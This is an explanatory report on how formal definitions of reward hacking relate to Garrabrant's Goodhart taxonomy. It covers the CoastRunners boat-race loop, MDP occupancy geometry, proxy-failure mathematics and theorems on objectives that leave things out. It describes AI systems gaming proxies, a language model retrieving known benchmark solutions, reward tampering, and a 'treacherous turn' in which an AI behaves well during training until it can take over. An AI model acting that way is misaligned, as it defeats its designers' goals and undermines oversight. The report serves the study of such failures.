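# Formal definitions of reward hacking and what they owe to the informal Goodhart taxonomy

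## What are a proxy, reward hacking and Goodhart's law?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores highly on the measure its designers chose but does badly at what they wanted. The best-known cases come from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. A program (the agent) acts in an environment, a reward function turns its behaviour into numbers, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Designers can seldom express everything they want as a number, so they pick something measurable that usually accompanies it. Economists met the same difficulty decades earlier in monetary policy, and call it Goodhart's law.

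### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, December 2016) describes a now standard example. OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players score points only by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark because they assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing. After training, the agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

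The true reward, or goal, is the function that scores behaviour by what the designer wants, which here is something like a fast finish. The proxy is the measurable function that the training algorithm optimises instead, which here is the game's score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. In the lagoon example, the training algorithm worked as designed, because it raised the game's score.

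OpenAI never wrote the true reward down as a formula. If that had been easy, its researchers could have trained the agent on it directly. Theorists still treat the true reward as a definite function that the designer does not know. This is a strong idealisation, but their theorems depend on it.

Skalse and colleagues give two other examples alongside the boat. In one, an evolved electronic circuit picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers instead of forming its own oscillator. In the other, universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look selective and climb the rankings. The university case differs from the boat race because it involves separate parties with separate aims, the ranking's compilers and the universities gaming it, whereas in the boat race only the training algorithm is optimising.

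Such failures now also occur outside toy settings. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects recent cases from leading language models. In one, the software company Cursor had an auditing model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Here the proxy is passing the benchmark, and the goal is the skill it is supposed to measure. Rogero finds the evidence mixed on whether more capable models hack more often.

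### Goodhart's sentence and its popular form

The British economist Charles Goodhart first stated the law in 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. His conference paper, reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), reviews the problems with a system of monetary control that the British authorities had adopted in 1971. Central banks at the time wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so many tried to control a monetary aggregate instead, which is a measure of the money in the economy.

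In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, Goodhart recalls that each country tended to target the aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust could explain part of this, but Goodhart noticed that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets. Goodhart therefore proposed the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

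Goodhart meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and says he based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, he says much the same, a little ruefully, and notes that he is better known for that line than for hundreds of serious articles.

Most people now know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart's Law*, trace that sentence to a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about examination performance.

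Neither sentence contains a mechanism, but Goodhart's later account gives two. First, the people being controlled have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet the target. This is also the core of the Lucas critique, a better-developed argument in economics about how behaviour changes when policy does. Second, the authorities want to report success, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others.

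Both wordings also omit harm to the goal, since they concern only a measure that stops being informative. A monetary aggregate could lose its relationship with inflation in a year when inflation happened to fall, and the law would still have held. In the boat race, by contrast, the problem is that the boat does not finish. Anyone formalizing Goodhart's law therefore has to choose whether to define the collapse of a relationship or the loss of something valuable, because either can happen without the other.

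In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant remark that people have interpreted the law so widely that its meaning may now be ambiguous. They also concede that their own categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

### Policies and expected return

The definitions of reward hacking published from 2022 onwards use the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has six parts:

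- a set S of states and a set A of actions;
- a transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state;
- a distribution μ over starting states;
- a reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward t steps in the future to γᵗ times its size.

For the boat, a state would record where the boats are and which targets are standing, and an action would be a setting of the controls.

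A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of that sequence is its discounted total reward. Chance enters through the starting state, the transitions and the policy itself, so theorists work with the average, the expected return:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

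Researchers study proxies by fixing everything in the MDP except the reward and defining two reward functions, one for the goal and one for the proxy. Each function ranks all policies by expected return. Whether the proxy is safe to optimise depends on how the two rankings compare.

### Why return is linear in occupancy

Expected return looks complicated, because a change to the policy in one state alters which states the agent reaches afterwards. A change of variables removes most of the difficulty. The occupancy measure of a policy is a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action, recording how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted:

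η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Skalse and colleagues call the same quantities visit counts. For γ below 1, the entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ). Expected return is a sum over time steps of the average reward at each step. Collecting the terms by state and action, instead of by time step, gives

J(π) = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a) = η · R

with the sum running over all pairs of state and action. This is a dot product: multiply each reward by its occupancy and add up.

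One example is a miniature boat race with two states, *course* and *lagoon*, and two actions, *stay* and *switch*. Switching moves the boat to the other state for the next step. The boat starts on the course. Because γ is ½, each row of occupancies adds up to 2. The true reward is 1 for staying on the course and 0 for everything else. The proxy is 1 for staying on the course, 0 for switching, and 3 for staying in the lagoon, where targets are plentiful.

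| Policy | course, stay | course, switch | lagoon, stay | lagoon, switch | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racer: always stays on the course | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Looper: switches to the lagoon at once, then stays there | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Coin-flipper: stays or switches with equal probability on the course, always stays in the lagoon | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 8/3 |
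| Ferry: always switches | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

For the coin-flipper, the boat is on the course at step t with probability (½)ᵗ, and discounting by (½)ᵗ reduces this to (¼)ᵗ. These terms sum to 4/3, split equally between staying and switching, so each gets 2/3. The discounts over all steps sum to 2, which leaves 2/3 for the lagoon. The proxy return is therefore 1 × 2/3 + 3 × 2/3 = 8/3.

The coin-flipper's occupancies are one third of the racer's plus two thirds of the looper's. Return is linear in occupancy, so the coin-flipper's returns are the same mixture of theirs. Its true return is (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2/3 and its proxy return is (2 + 3 + 3)/3 = 8/3. Return is not linear in the action probabilities, however. The coin-flipper's chance of staying on the course is halfway between the racer's and the looper's, but its true return is 2/3, below the halfway value of 1. The boat would have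 to stay on the course with probability 2/3 at each step to get a true return of 1.

Linearity also lets us describe the problem geometrically. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard result that the occupancy measures of all possible policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners come from deterministic policies (those that never randomise). In the miniature race, the polytope is a triangle with the racer, the looper and the ferry at its corners. The example has four deterministic policies, but two of them have the same occupancy measure because they stay on the course forever and differ only in what they would do in the lagoon, which they never reach.

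Each reward function defines a direction across this triangle in which return increases at a constant rate, so some corner always has the highest return. The racer's corner has the highest true return, and the looper's has the highest proxy return. Moving along the edge from the racer to the looper steadily raises proxy return and lowers true return.

Skalse and colleagues call linearity a key insight behind their results, and Karwowski and colleagues say many of theirs depend on it. Linearity holds because rewards add up over time and each reward depends only on the current state and action. A goal that depends on the whole history of a run, such as never hitting another boat, fits the model only if the state records that history.

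### The works and the two questions

Six works carry most of the story. NeurIPS and ICLR, where the four formal papers appeared, are leading machine-learning conferences.

- **December 2017.** Scott Garrabrant posts *Goodhart Taxonomy* on the forum LessWrong. It names four ways for a proxy to fail: regressional (selection picks up noise), extremal (the old relationship gives out at extreme values), causal (acting on the proxy does not move the goal) and adversarial (another agent exploits the proxy).
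- **March 2018.** David Manheim and Garrabrant expand the post into a paper, which Garrabrant introduces in MIRI's *New paper*.
- **NeurIPS 2020.** Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that leave out some of what the true reward depends on.
- **NeurIPS 2022.** Skalse and colleagues ask when an improvement on the proxy could ever make the true reward worse.
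- **ICLR 2024.** Karwowski and colleagues, whose preprint dates from 2023, measure and explain cases in which true reward rises and then falls as optimisation of the proxy goes on.
- **ICLR 2025.** Cassidy Laidlaw and coauthors define reward hacking by comparison with ordinary reference behaviour. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, presents the idea in a talk that begins, once again, with the boat.

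All four conference papers came out after the taxonomy, so their authors could have drawn on it. This report examines whether they did, and whether their formal definitions preserve the taxonomy's four distinctions, regardless of what the authors had read.

A paper can draw on the taxonomy by citing it or by using its distinctions. Citation is the easiest connection to verify but the weakest evidence of influence, since authors cite plenty of work that had no effect on their own. Use is stronger evidence, and a paper uses the taxonomy's distinctions if its own definitions or theorems would have to change without them. A paper may also resemble the taxonomy without having drawn on it, because its authors reached the same idea independently through economics or the geometry of MDPs. Publication dates can't show which of these happened, only rule out influence from a later work on an earlier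 one.

A distinction in the taxonomy survives formalisation if two failures that the taxonomy puts in different categories also come out differently under the formal definition. This test does not depend on what anyone read. The miniature race shows why a definition that only compares rankings might not preserve the distinction. Such a definition uses only the true returns of the racer and the looper, 2 and 0, and their proxy returns, 2 and 3. The looper's inflated 3 could come from a faulty sensor in the lagoon, from a scoring rule that was accurate only on the open course, or from a rival who planted extra targets in the lagoon. The four numbers would be the same in each case.

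## What did the forum taxonomy distinguish?

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant argues that at least four separate mechanisms can make a proxy fail once someone optimises it. V stands for the goal and U for the proxy. Both are numbers attached to "worlds", which can be almost anything that has both values, such as a policy, a plan or a basketball player. Optimising can mean choosing the worlds with the highest proxy values or acting on a world to raise its proxy value, and much of the taxonomy depends on this difference.

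### The four mechanisms

Most of Garrabrant's short examples come from basketball, which a reader suggested in the comments. Height is usually the proxy and playing ability is the goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. If the proxy is the goal plus an unrelated error, U = V + X, then a world with a very large U probably has both a large V and a large X. Selecting for a high proxy therefore also selects for error, and the goal tends to be lower than the proxy indicates. For example, height helps in basketball, but the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

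Extremal Goodhart occurs when the worlds with extreme proxy values differ from the ordinary worlds in which people observed the correlation. Such worlds are rare, so the goal can be low in all of them without disturbing the correlation in the data. In one of Garrabrant's examples, height is a proxy for basketball ability. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, but he needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. Garrabrant's other example is the human taste for sugar, which evolved when sugar was scarce and went along with good nutrition. One reader objected that extremal Goodhart is only extrapolation beyond the data. Garrabrant replied that it counts as Goodhart's law when the optimisation itself takes the proxy beyond the data.

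Causal Goodhart occurs when the goal V causes the proxy U, or when some third thing causes both. The two are correlated, but raising U by a route that bypasses V does not change V. The basketball example swaps the roles of height and skill. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players tend to be tall, and takes up basketball. A reader proposed a version that keeps height as the proxy, in which a college team puts its players in high heels.

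Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent, whose goal W competes with V for the same resources. If this agent knows that someone is selecting on U, it has a reason to make high U coincide with high W, and so to stop high U coinciding with high V. For instance, aspiring NBA players might lie about their height. In Garrabrant's AI example, the "treacherous turn", a system behaves well in training because it is not yet powerful enough to take over. The proxy is that the system does what people want during training, and the goal is that it does so forever. Garrabrant considers adversarial failure the main mechanism behind the original Goodhart's law, which fits Goodhart's later account of the law.

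Garrabrant admitted he had no good AI example of causal Goodhart. He explained that most AI systems did not act in environments where the problem would arise, and that the error was easy to avoid in those that did. Other forum writers later proposed reward tampering as an example. For instance, a program rewarded for delivering diamonds could alter its reward function so that rocks count too, which would increase its reward without increasing the number of diamonds.

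### Noise with numbers

The regressional case is easy to calculate. Let the goal V and the error X be independent, each following the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two contribute equally to the variation in U, so on average each accounts for half of any proxy value:

E[V | U = u] = u/2

At a proxy value of 4, the expected values of the goal and the error are both 2. Anyone who expected the goal to be 4 would be disappointed, but a proxy value of 5 would still be better because it raises the expected value of the goal to 2.5.

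Garrabrant also describes the effect in percentiles. In this example, the top 1% of worlds by proxy have an average goal value of about 1.9, compared with about 2.7 for the top 1% by goal value. The selector loses the difference because it has to use the proxy.

If noise is the only problem, Garrabrant still advises choosing the option with the highest proxy value, and using a more tightly correlated proxy if there is one. To avoid the disappointment, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) recommends replacing the raw proxy with a Bayes estimate, which here means halving it. Halving every value leaves the order of the options unchanged, so the selector makes the same choice with more accurate expectations.

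With other kinds of noise, the Bayes estimate can also improve the choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe a standard normal goal and a proxy that is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with even odds. Suppose two options have proxy values of 11 and −8. Goal values of 21 and −18 are practically impossible, so the first option must have a goal value of 1 and the second a value of 2, which makes the second option better despite its lower proxy value.

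The advice to choose the option with the highest proxy value also depends on the error having light tails, meaning that huge errors are extremely rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* warns against optimising too hard when huge errors are more common.

### A boundary with numbers

For the extremal case, Garrabrant starts with two correlated normal variables and keeps only the points inside a disc. The variables remain correlated within the disc, but its edge limits which combinations of proxy and goal are possible.

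With a correlation of 0.8 and a radius of 5 (so U² + V² can be at most 25), the cut removes only about one point in 5,000 and leaves the correlation at 0.80 to two decimal places, so nobody looking at ordinary data would notice the boundary.

| Proxy value | Expected goal without the boundary | Highest goal possible in the disc | Expected goal in the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
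| 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

The boundary hardly matters up to a proxy value of 3. The expected goal peaks at about 2.7, when the proxy is near 3.7, and then falls to 0 at the rim, where the proxy is 5. The correlation has no influence on the outcome there, because only one point in the disc has that proxy value.

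Garrabrant measures the strength of optimisation by how many points someone samples before taking the one with the highest proxy value. A proxy value above 3.7 turns up about once in 20,000 draws, and one above 4.9 about once in tens of trillions, so a moderate search would do well here and only an enormous one would ruin the outcome. How much searching it takes to ruin the outcome depends on where the boundary lies, which the selector may not know.

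The selector should take the highest proxy value on offer in the example with only normal noise, but should stop early near the boundary in the other. Quantilization is one formal way to stop early, and Demski and Garrabrant discuss it as a partial remedy for extremal failure. It starts from a trusted distribution of options, whose average error is known to be below some number c, and chooses at random from the top fraction f of that distribution. Even if all the error lies in that fraction, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. If c is 0.01, the expected overestimate is at most 0.1 when choosing from the top 10% and at most 1 when choosing from the top 1%. Demski and Garrabrant note that the method does not include a way to obtain a trusted distribution.

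### How to tell the four apart

Garrabrant's test for causal failure is whether it goes away when one samples worlds with a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise the value. For example, someone who picks the best basketball players out of a thousand people will get a tall group, although practising basketball makes nobody taller.

To separate extremal from regressional failure, Garrabrant uses the correlated normal distribution without the disc. The expected goal then keeps rising with the proxy, by 0.8 for each unit in the example above, so extremal failure never appears. Regressional failure remains, because the point with the highest proxy is often not the one with the highest goal. With the disc added, hard optimisation makes things worse instead of only missing the best point. When a reader asked whether extremal failure was a special case of regressional failure, Garrabrant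 said no, but conceded that one cannot separate them completely because regressional failure is always present.

Adversarial failure requires another agent, while extremal failure can occur without one, as it did for Wadlow. The two can also combine, because an adversary can more easily manipulate the few worlds with extreme proxy values than all worlds at once.

These tests examine different things: how the proxy value rises, what distribution the worlds come from, and who else is present. One failure can therefore belong to several categories. The result of Garrabrant's sampling test also depends on which population is sampled, which the test does not specify. In the boat race, a high score plausibly did go along with finishing the course in the runs of human players. If so, picking the highest-scoring human run would have found a decent racer and avoided the failure. Sampling from all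 possible ways of steering the boat would still have produced the failure, because it would eventually have turned up the lagoon loop.

Demski and Garrabrant add that, as optimisation becomes more powerful, regressional failure tends to appear first, followed roughly in order by causal, extremal and adversarial failure. They argue that adversarial failure comes last because adversaries do not want to start manipulating while someone is still testing them, and because adversaries that arise inside the system's own search appear only once that search is powerful enough.

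### What the 2018 paper added

Manheim and Garrabrant add a decision-maker, the regulator. Each possible state s of the system has a goal value G(s) and a value M(s) on the metric, which is their name for the proxy. The regulator cannot act on G directly, so it sets a threshold c, permits only states with M(s) ≥ c, and optimises harder by raising c.

They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between the goal and its proxy. Like Goodhart's own wording, this definition does not mention harm to the goal, and in the noise example the relationship weakens while the goal improves. If the regulator permits only states with a proxy value of at least 3, the correlation between proxy and goal among the permitted states falls from 0.71 to about 0.31, while the average goal value rises from 0 to about 1.75.

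Manheim and Garrabrant then divide extremal failure into two kinds. In *model insufficiency*, one relationship holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned a simplified version of it. Suppose the goal equals m − m²/100 when the metric is m, and all the data come from metric values between 0 and 5. The second term never exceeds 0.25 in that range, so the rule "the goal equals the metric" fits the data closely. But the goal peaks at 25 when the metric is 50 and falls back to 0 when the metric is 100. In a *change of regime*, the regulator may have learned the relationship correctly for the observed region, but a different one applies beyond it. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, which changes the relationship between measured wind speed and damage.

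Both kinds of extremal failure, like regressional failure, need only selection. Causal failure requires the regulator to intervene, and the paper describes three ways of doing so:

- *Shared cause intervention.* The regulator acts on something that drives both the metric and the goal. If a teacher trains general test-taking skill, pupils may improve on two correlated tests, but the scores on one test then become a weaker guide to the scores on the other.
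- *Intermediary intervention.* The goal affects the metric through some intermediate variable, and the regulator sets that variable directly. For example, learning affects exam scores through the answers pupils write, and a teacher could dictate the answers.
- *Metric manipulation.* The regulator sets the metric itself, as when a teacher simply changes the grades.

This account of causal failure differs from Garrabrant's in the post, where an intervention fails to raise the goal because the goal's correlation with the metric is not causal in the right way. The person who takes up basketball to grow taller fits both accounts, since practice is a kind of metric manipulation. Shared cause intervention fits only the later account, because the goal may improve while its relationship with the metric weakens. Manheim and Garrabrant also say that causal failure can occur without uncertainty or misunderstanding.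 Their example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they change the wind.

Manheim (2018) drew a sharper distinction in a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, saying that a wrong causal model can lead to regressional or extremal failure, but that the failure is causal only if the regulator's action changes the causal structure. For instance, someone might remove birds because they eat crops and overlook that the birds also eat other pests. The post also calls causal failure "always a mistake of understanding", which is hard to reconcile with the paper. A year later, Demski and Garrabrant returned to the original version, using the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. "Causal Goodhart" may therefore refer to either a mistaken inference from a correlation or an action that disrupts a relationship.

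Manheim also disputed Garrabrant's remedy, which was to infer the causal structure statistically and check that the proxy causes the goal before intervening. Manheim replied that even randomised trials do not reveal causal structure well unless they test every combination of factors. Garrabrant had thought causal errors were easy to avoid in AI, but Manheim thought they were rare only because people chose a system's possible actions and tested it in well-specified toy worlds. Manheim expected these errors to appear once systems were fully deployed.

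### Campbell's law and the cobras

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial category by whether the regulator offers the other agent an incentive. They name the case where it does not after Campbell's law, which is closely related to Goodhart's and holds that using a social indicator to make decisions creates pressure to corrupt it.

In this model, the regulator's metric is its goal plus an error, M_R = G_R + X. The agent sees this metric and chooses its own, M_A = G_A · X, where G_A is the agent's goal. If X averages zero, M_A is uncorrelated with G_A across all states, because a negative X gives a good state a low score as often as a positive X gives it a high one. But the regulator's selection favours states with a large positive X, for the same reason as in regressional failure, and among those states M_A rises with G_A. So if the agent has already removed states with low M_A, the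 regulator completes the selection for it.

In a cobra effect, the regulator adds the metric to the agent's goals. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In what the paper calls the normal version, the agent raises the metric through a cause the regulator had not considered, such as breeding. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects harder on the metric, which produces regressional or extremal failure.

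These cases all work through noise, extremes or causal intervention. They are adversarial because someone other than the regulator triggers the mechanism. In the paper's example of a teacher who changes grades, the failure is causal if the teacher is the regulator, but adversarial if the teacher works for a regulator who judges schools by their grades.

### Objections on the forum

One critic on LessWrong argued that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law. If taller basketball players are better on average at every height, then height remains as good a measure among seven-footers as it was before. It was always imperfect, and optimisation did not make it worse. The critic preferred to reserve the name for failures beyond the error that comes with any imperfect measure, but granted that people may underestimate how large this error becomes at the extremes.

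In the noise example, an extra unit of proxy is worth half a unit of goal at any level, so in that sense the relationship never collapses. But the correlation among the selected states falls from 0.71 to 0.31, which is a collapse under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. The critic knew that correlations shrink over a narrower range but doubted that Garrabrant meant this. A formal definition that requires the goal to get worse will exclude the plain regressional case.

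The critic also found the adversarial category too broad to be useful. It could cover both an AI system that deceives the people it reports to and executives at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae who inflated earnings statements to collect bonuses. Manheim replied that the paper had already described this category as less clear than the others and in need of further work. Manheim later held that all failures involving several agents are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

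The third complaint was that the taxonomy mixes its criteria. Garrabrant defined the regressional and extremal categories statistically and the adversarial one by the presence of an agent, which makes it hard to show that the categories never overlap or that they cover everything. The critic later accepted the mixture because no single formalism seems to capture Goodhart's law. Garrabrant had never claimed complete coverage, and Manheim and Garrabrant say the forms often occur together.

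The overlap makes cases hard to classify. Another forum writer tried to sort the ways other people's agreement can mislead, one of which is having power over them. The writer classified power as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again.

*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (Mateusz, 2025) tried to replace the mixed criteria with a single one. It treats every Goodhart failure as a mistake about a causal diagram linking an intervention, a target and a measurement. The mistake can be about which variables affect which, the form of the dependence, or the distribution of the random components. Causal Goodhart is a mistake of the first kind, and extremal Goodhart is a special case of the second. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the environment has changed since the agent learned the diagram. Regressional Goodhart changes the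 most. Nothing in such a diagram can influence its random components, so Mateusz cannot treat Garrabrant's "noise" as random, and redescribes it as a direct path from the intervention to the measurement that bypasses the target. This closely resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, which they had classed as a causal failure.

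## What does it cost to leave things out of an objective?

Designers can also leave something out of an objective, through oversight or because nobody can measure it. Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. This may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

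In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved theorems about the danger of leaving things out of an objective. They took their framing from the economics of incomplete contracts and mention the Goodhart taxonomy once, in their related work section. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-reviewer wanted to see more theory papers that start a discussion by "formalizing accepted lore".

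### The model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the designer the human and the AI system the robot. Their model has no policies or expected returns. A state of the world s is a list of L numbers, called attributes, one for each thing the human values. The model also includes:

- true utility U(s), which plays the part of the true reward. It is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so more of any one thing is better if the rest stay the same;
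- a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, which limits the possible states. C is also continuous and strictly increasing, so raising any attribute uses up some of a limited budget;
- a lower bound bᵢ on each attribute i;
- a proxy Ũ, which depends on only J of the attributes, with J less than L. The others are the unmentioned attributes.

The robot moves the world along a continuous path through possible states. Over time it brings the proxy as close as it can to its maximum, or keeps raising it forever if there is no maximum. The human knows nothing else about the path, so the theorems must hold for every such path. Nothing in the model is random, and only the robot changes the world.

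The theorems are about harm to the goal, and correlation plays no part in them.

### A recommendation system

The paper's example is a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, which represents limited user attention and screen space. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with high diversity and well-being.

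To keep the arithmetic simple, let the two attributes in the proxy both equal a, and the two left out both equal c. If the system uses its whole budget, a² + c² = 50.

| a | c | Proxy (2a) | True utility (2a + 2c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises all the way down the table. True utility climbs to 20, its maximum, and then falls below where it started, because further increases in a reduce c by more and more. When a is 1, a small increase in a reduces c by only a seventh as much. When a is 5, c falls by as much as a rises, and when a is 7, c falls by seven times as much. The last step in the table adds 0.14 to the proxy and takes 1.9 from true utility.

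Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the same rise and fall, and found that utility ended below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy. Whether utility ends lower depends on the starting point, though. A wasteful system with all four attributes at 3 has a true utility of 12, and optimising the same proxy would raise that utility to 14.1.

### Why unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum

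Theorem 1 covers any continuous, strictly increasing proxy based on fewer than L attributes. If the robot's path converges to a state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound in that state.

To see why, suppose the robot settled in a state where diversity, which the proxy leaves out, was still above its minimum. Lowering diversity slightly would free some of the budget, because C is strictly increasing. Because C is also continuous, the freed budget would allow at least a tiny increase in revenue. The proxy does not depend on diversity and rises with revenue, so it would be higher in the new state. The robot therefore had not maximised the proxy, and could not have settled in the original state.

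A robot that maximises the proxy will give up any amount of diversity for any increase in revenue, however small.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising, and add that the final state may still be optimal. People might care so little about an unmentioned attribute, or have to give up so much else to get it, that the best state also has it at its minimum.

### When the loss has no limit

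Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the robot can do unlimited damage. It uses the term *u-costly*, where u is any chosen level of utility. Roughly, optimising a proxy is u-costly if true utility always ends up at u or lower. The exact definition has two parts, because the robot's path may keep fluctuating:

- On any path where the limit superior of the proxy equals its highest possible value, the limit inferior of true utility is at most u. In other words, if the proxy keeps coming back to values near its maximum, true utility keeps coming back to values near u or below it.
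- If the proxy converges to its highest possible value, the limit of true utility is at most u.

The theorem states that the following two conditions are equivalent:

1. For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
2. For every number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy based on J < L attributes, and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

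A set of this kind is compact if it includes its edges and does not extend to infinity in any direction. It includes its edges because U and C are continuous, so it is compact if the acceptable states do not extend to infinity. The lower bounds cannot prevent them from doing so, because the set is defined without those bounds.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example of how compactness leads to unlimited loss. True utility is the sum of two attributes, x + y, but a robot maximizes only the proxy x, subject to the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If y cannot go below 0, the robot ends with x at 4.25 and a true utility of 4.25. If y can fall to −5, the robot raises x to 4.32 and true utility drops to −0.7. If y can fall to −100, x rises by less than another 0.01 and true utility drops to about −96.

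In this example x can never exceed 4.32, so any state with a utility of at least u must have y at u − 4.32 or higher. These states therefore fill a limited region, and one of them has the highest x. From there the robot can still gain a little x by lowering y, if the bound on y allows it. Any state with this higher x lies outside the region, so its utility is below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same steps in their proof, which covers any number of attributes and any incomplete proxy.

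For the other direction, Neth gives an example in which compactness fails. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and true utility is x + 2y. Giving up a unit of x allows one more unit of y, which always raises true utility by 1. If the proxy is y, the robot makes this exchange, and true utility rises with the proxy however low x can go. If the proxy is x, each extra unit of x requires giving up a unit of y, which lowers true utility by 1. But the theorem's guarantee covers every incomplete proxy, so one harmless proxy is enough to show that it fails here.

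Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how to construct such a proxy whenever compactness fails. In that case, some attribute rises or falls without limit along a sequence of acceptable states. If the attribute rises, it can be the proxy alone. If it falls, they leave it out and use the other attributes to build a proxy that rises along the sequence. Either way, the robot can maximise the proxy on a path that keeps returning to a utility of at least u.

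They also give a simpler test for compactness, based on the *sensitivity* of an attribute. This is the extra utility that one more unit of budget would buy if spent on that attribute:

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Compactness holds if three conditions are all met. First, U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. Second, the sensitivity of each attribute never increases as that attribute grows, and it tends to 0. Third, the marginal cost of each attribute stays above some positive number. Sensitivity can fall because of diminishing returns or rising costs.

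### The example does not satisfy the theorem

The recommendation example only partly meets the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that it meets them. The set of acceptable states is compact, because the constraint alone confines every state to a ball of radius 10. But the sum of squares is not strictly increasing once attributes can be negative. A diversity of −3 uses as much of the budget as a diversity of +3, so pushing diversity below 0 uses up the robot's budget instead of freeing it.

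The robot therefore stops at c = 0 even if the lower bound is −1,000, and true utility stays at 14.1. Theorem 1 would wrongly put the unmentioned attributes at their lower bounds here, and Theorem 2 would wrongly let true utility fall below any level, although no state in the ball has a utility below −20.

If the lower bounds are 0, the constraint is strictly increasing across all the states the robot can reach, so Theorem 1 applies and correctly predicts the last row of the table. The loss in this example is limited. An unlimited loss would require the constraint to include a term that keeps falling as an attribute decreases, as 2ʸ does in Neth's example.

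### Keeping everything else constant

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. For both, they assume compactness. They also assume that U is concave and C is convex, which roughly means that marginal returns do not increase and marginal costs do not fall.

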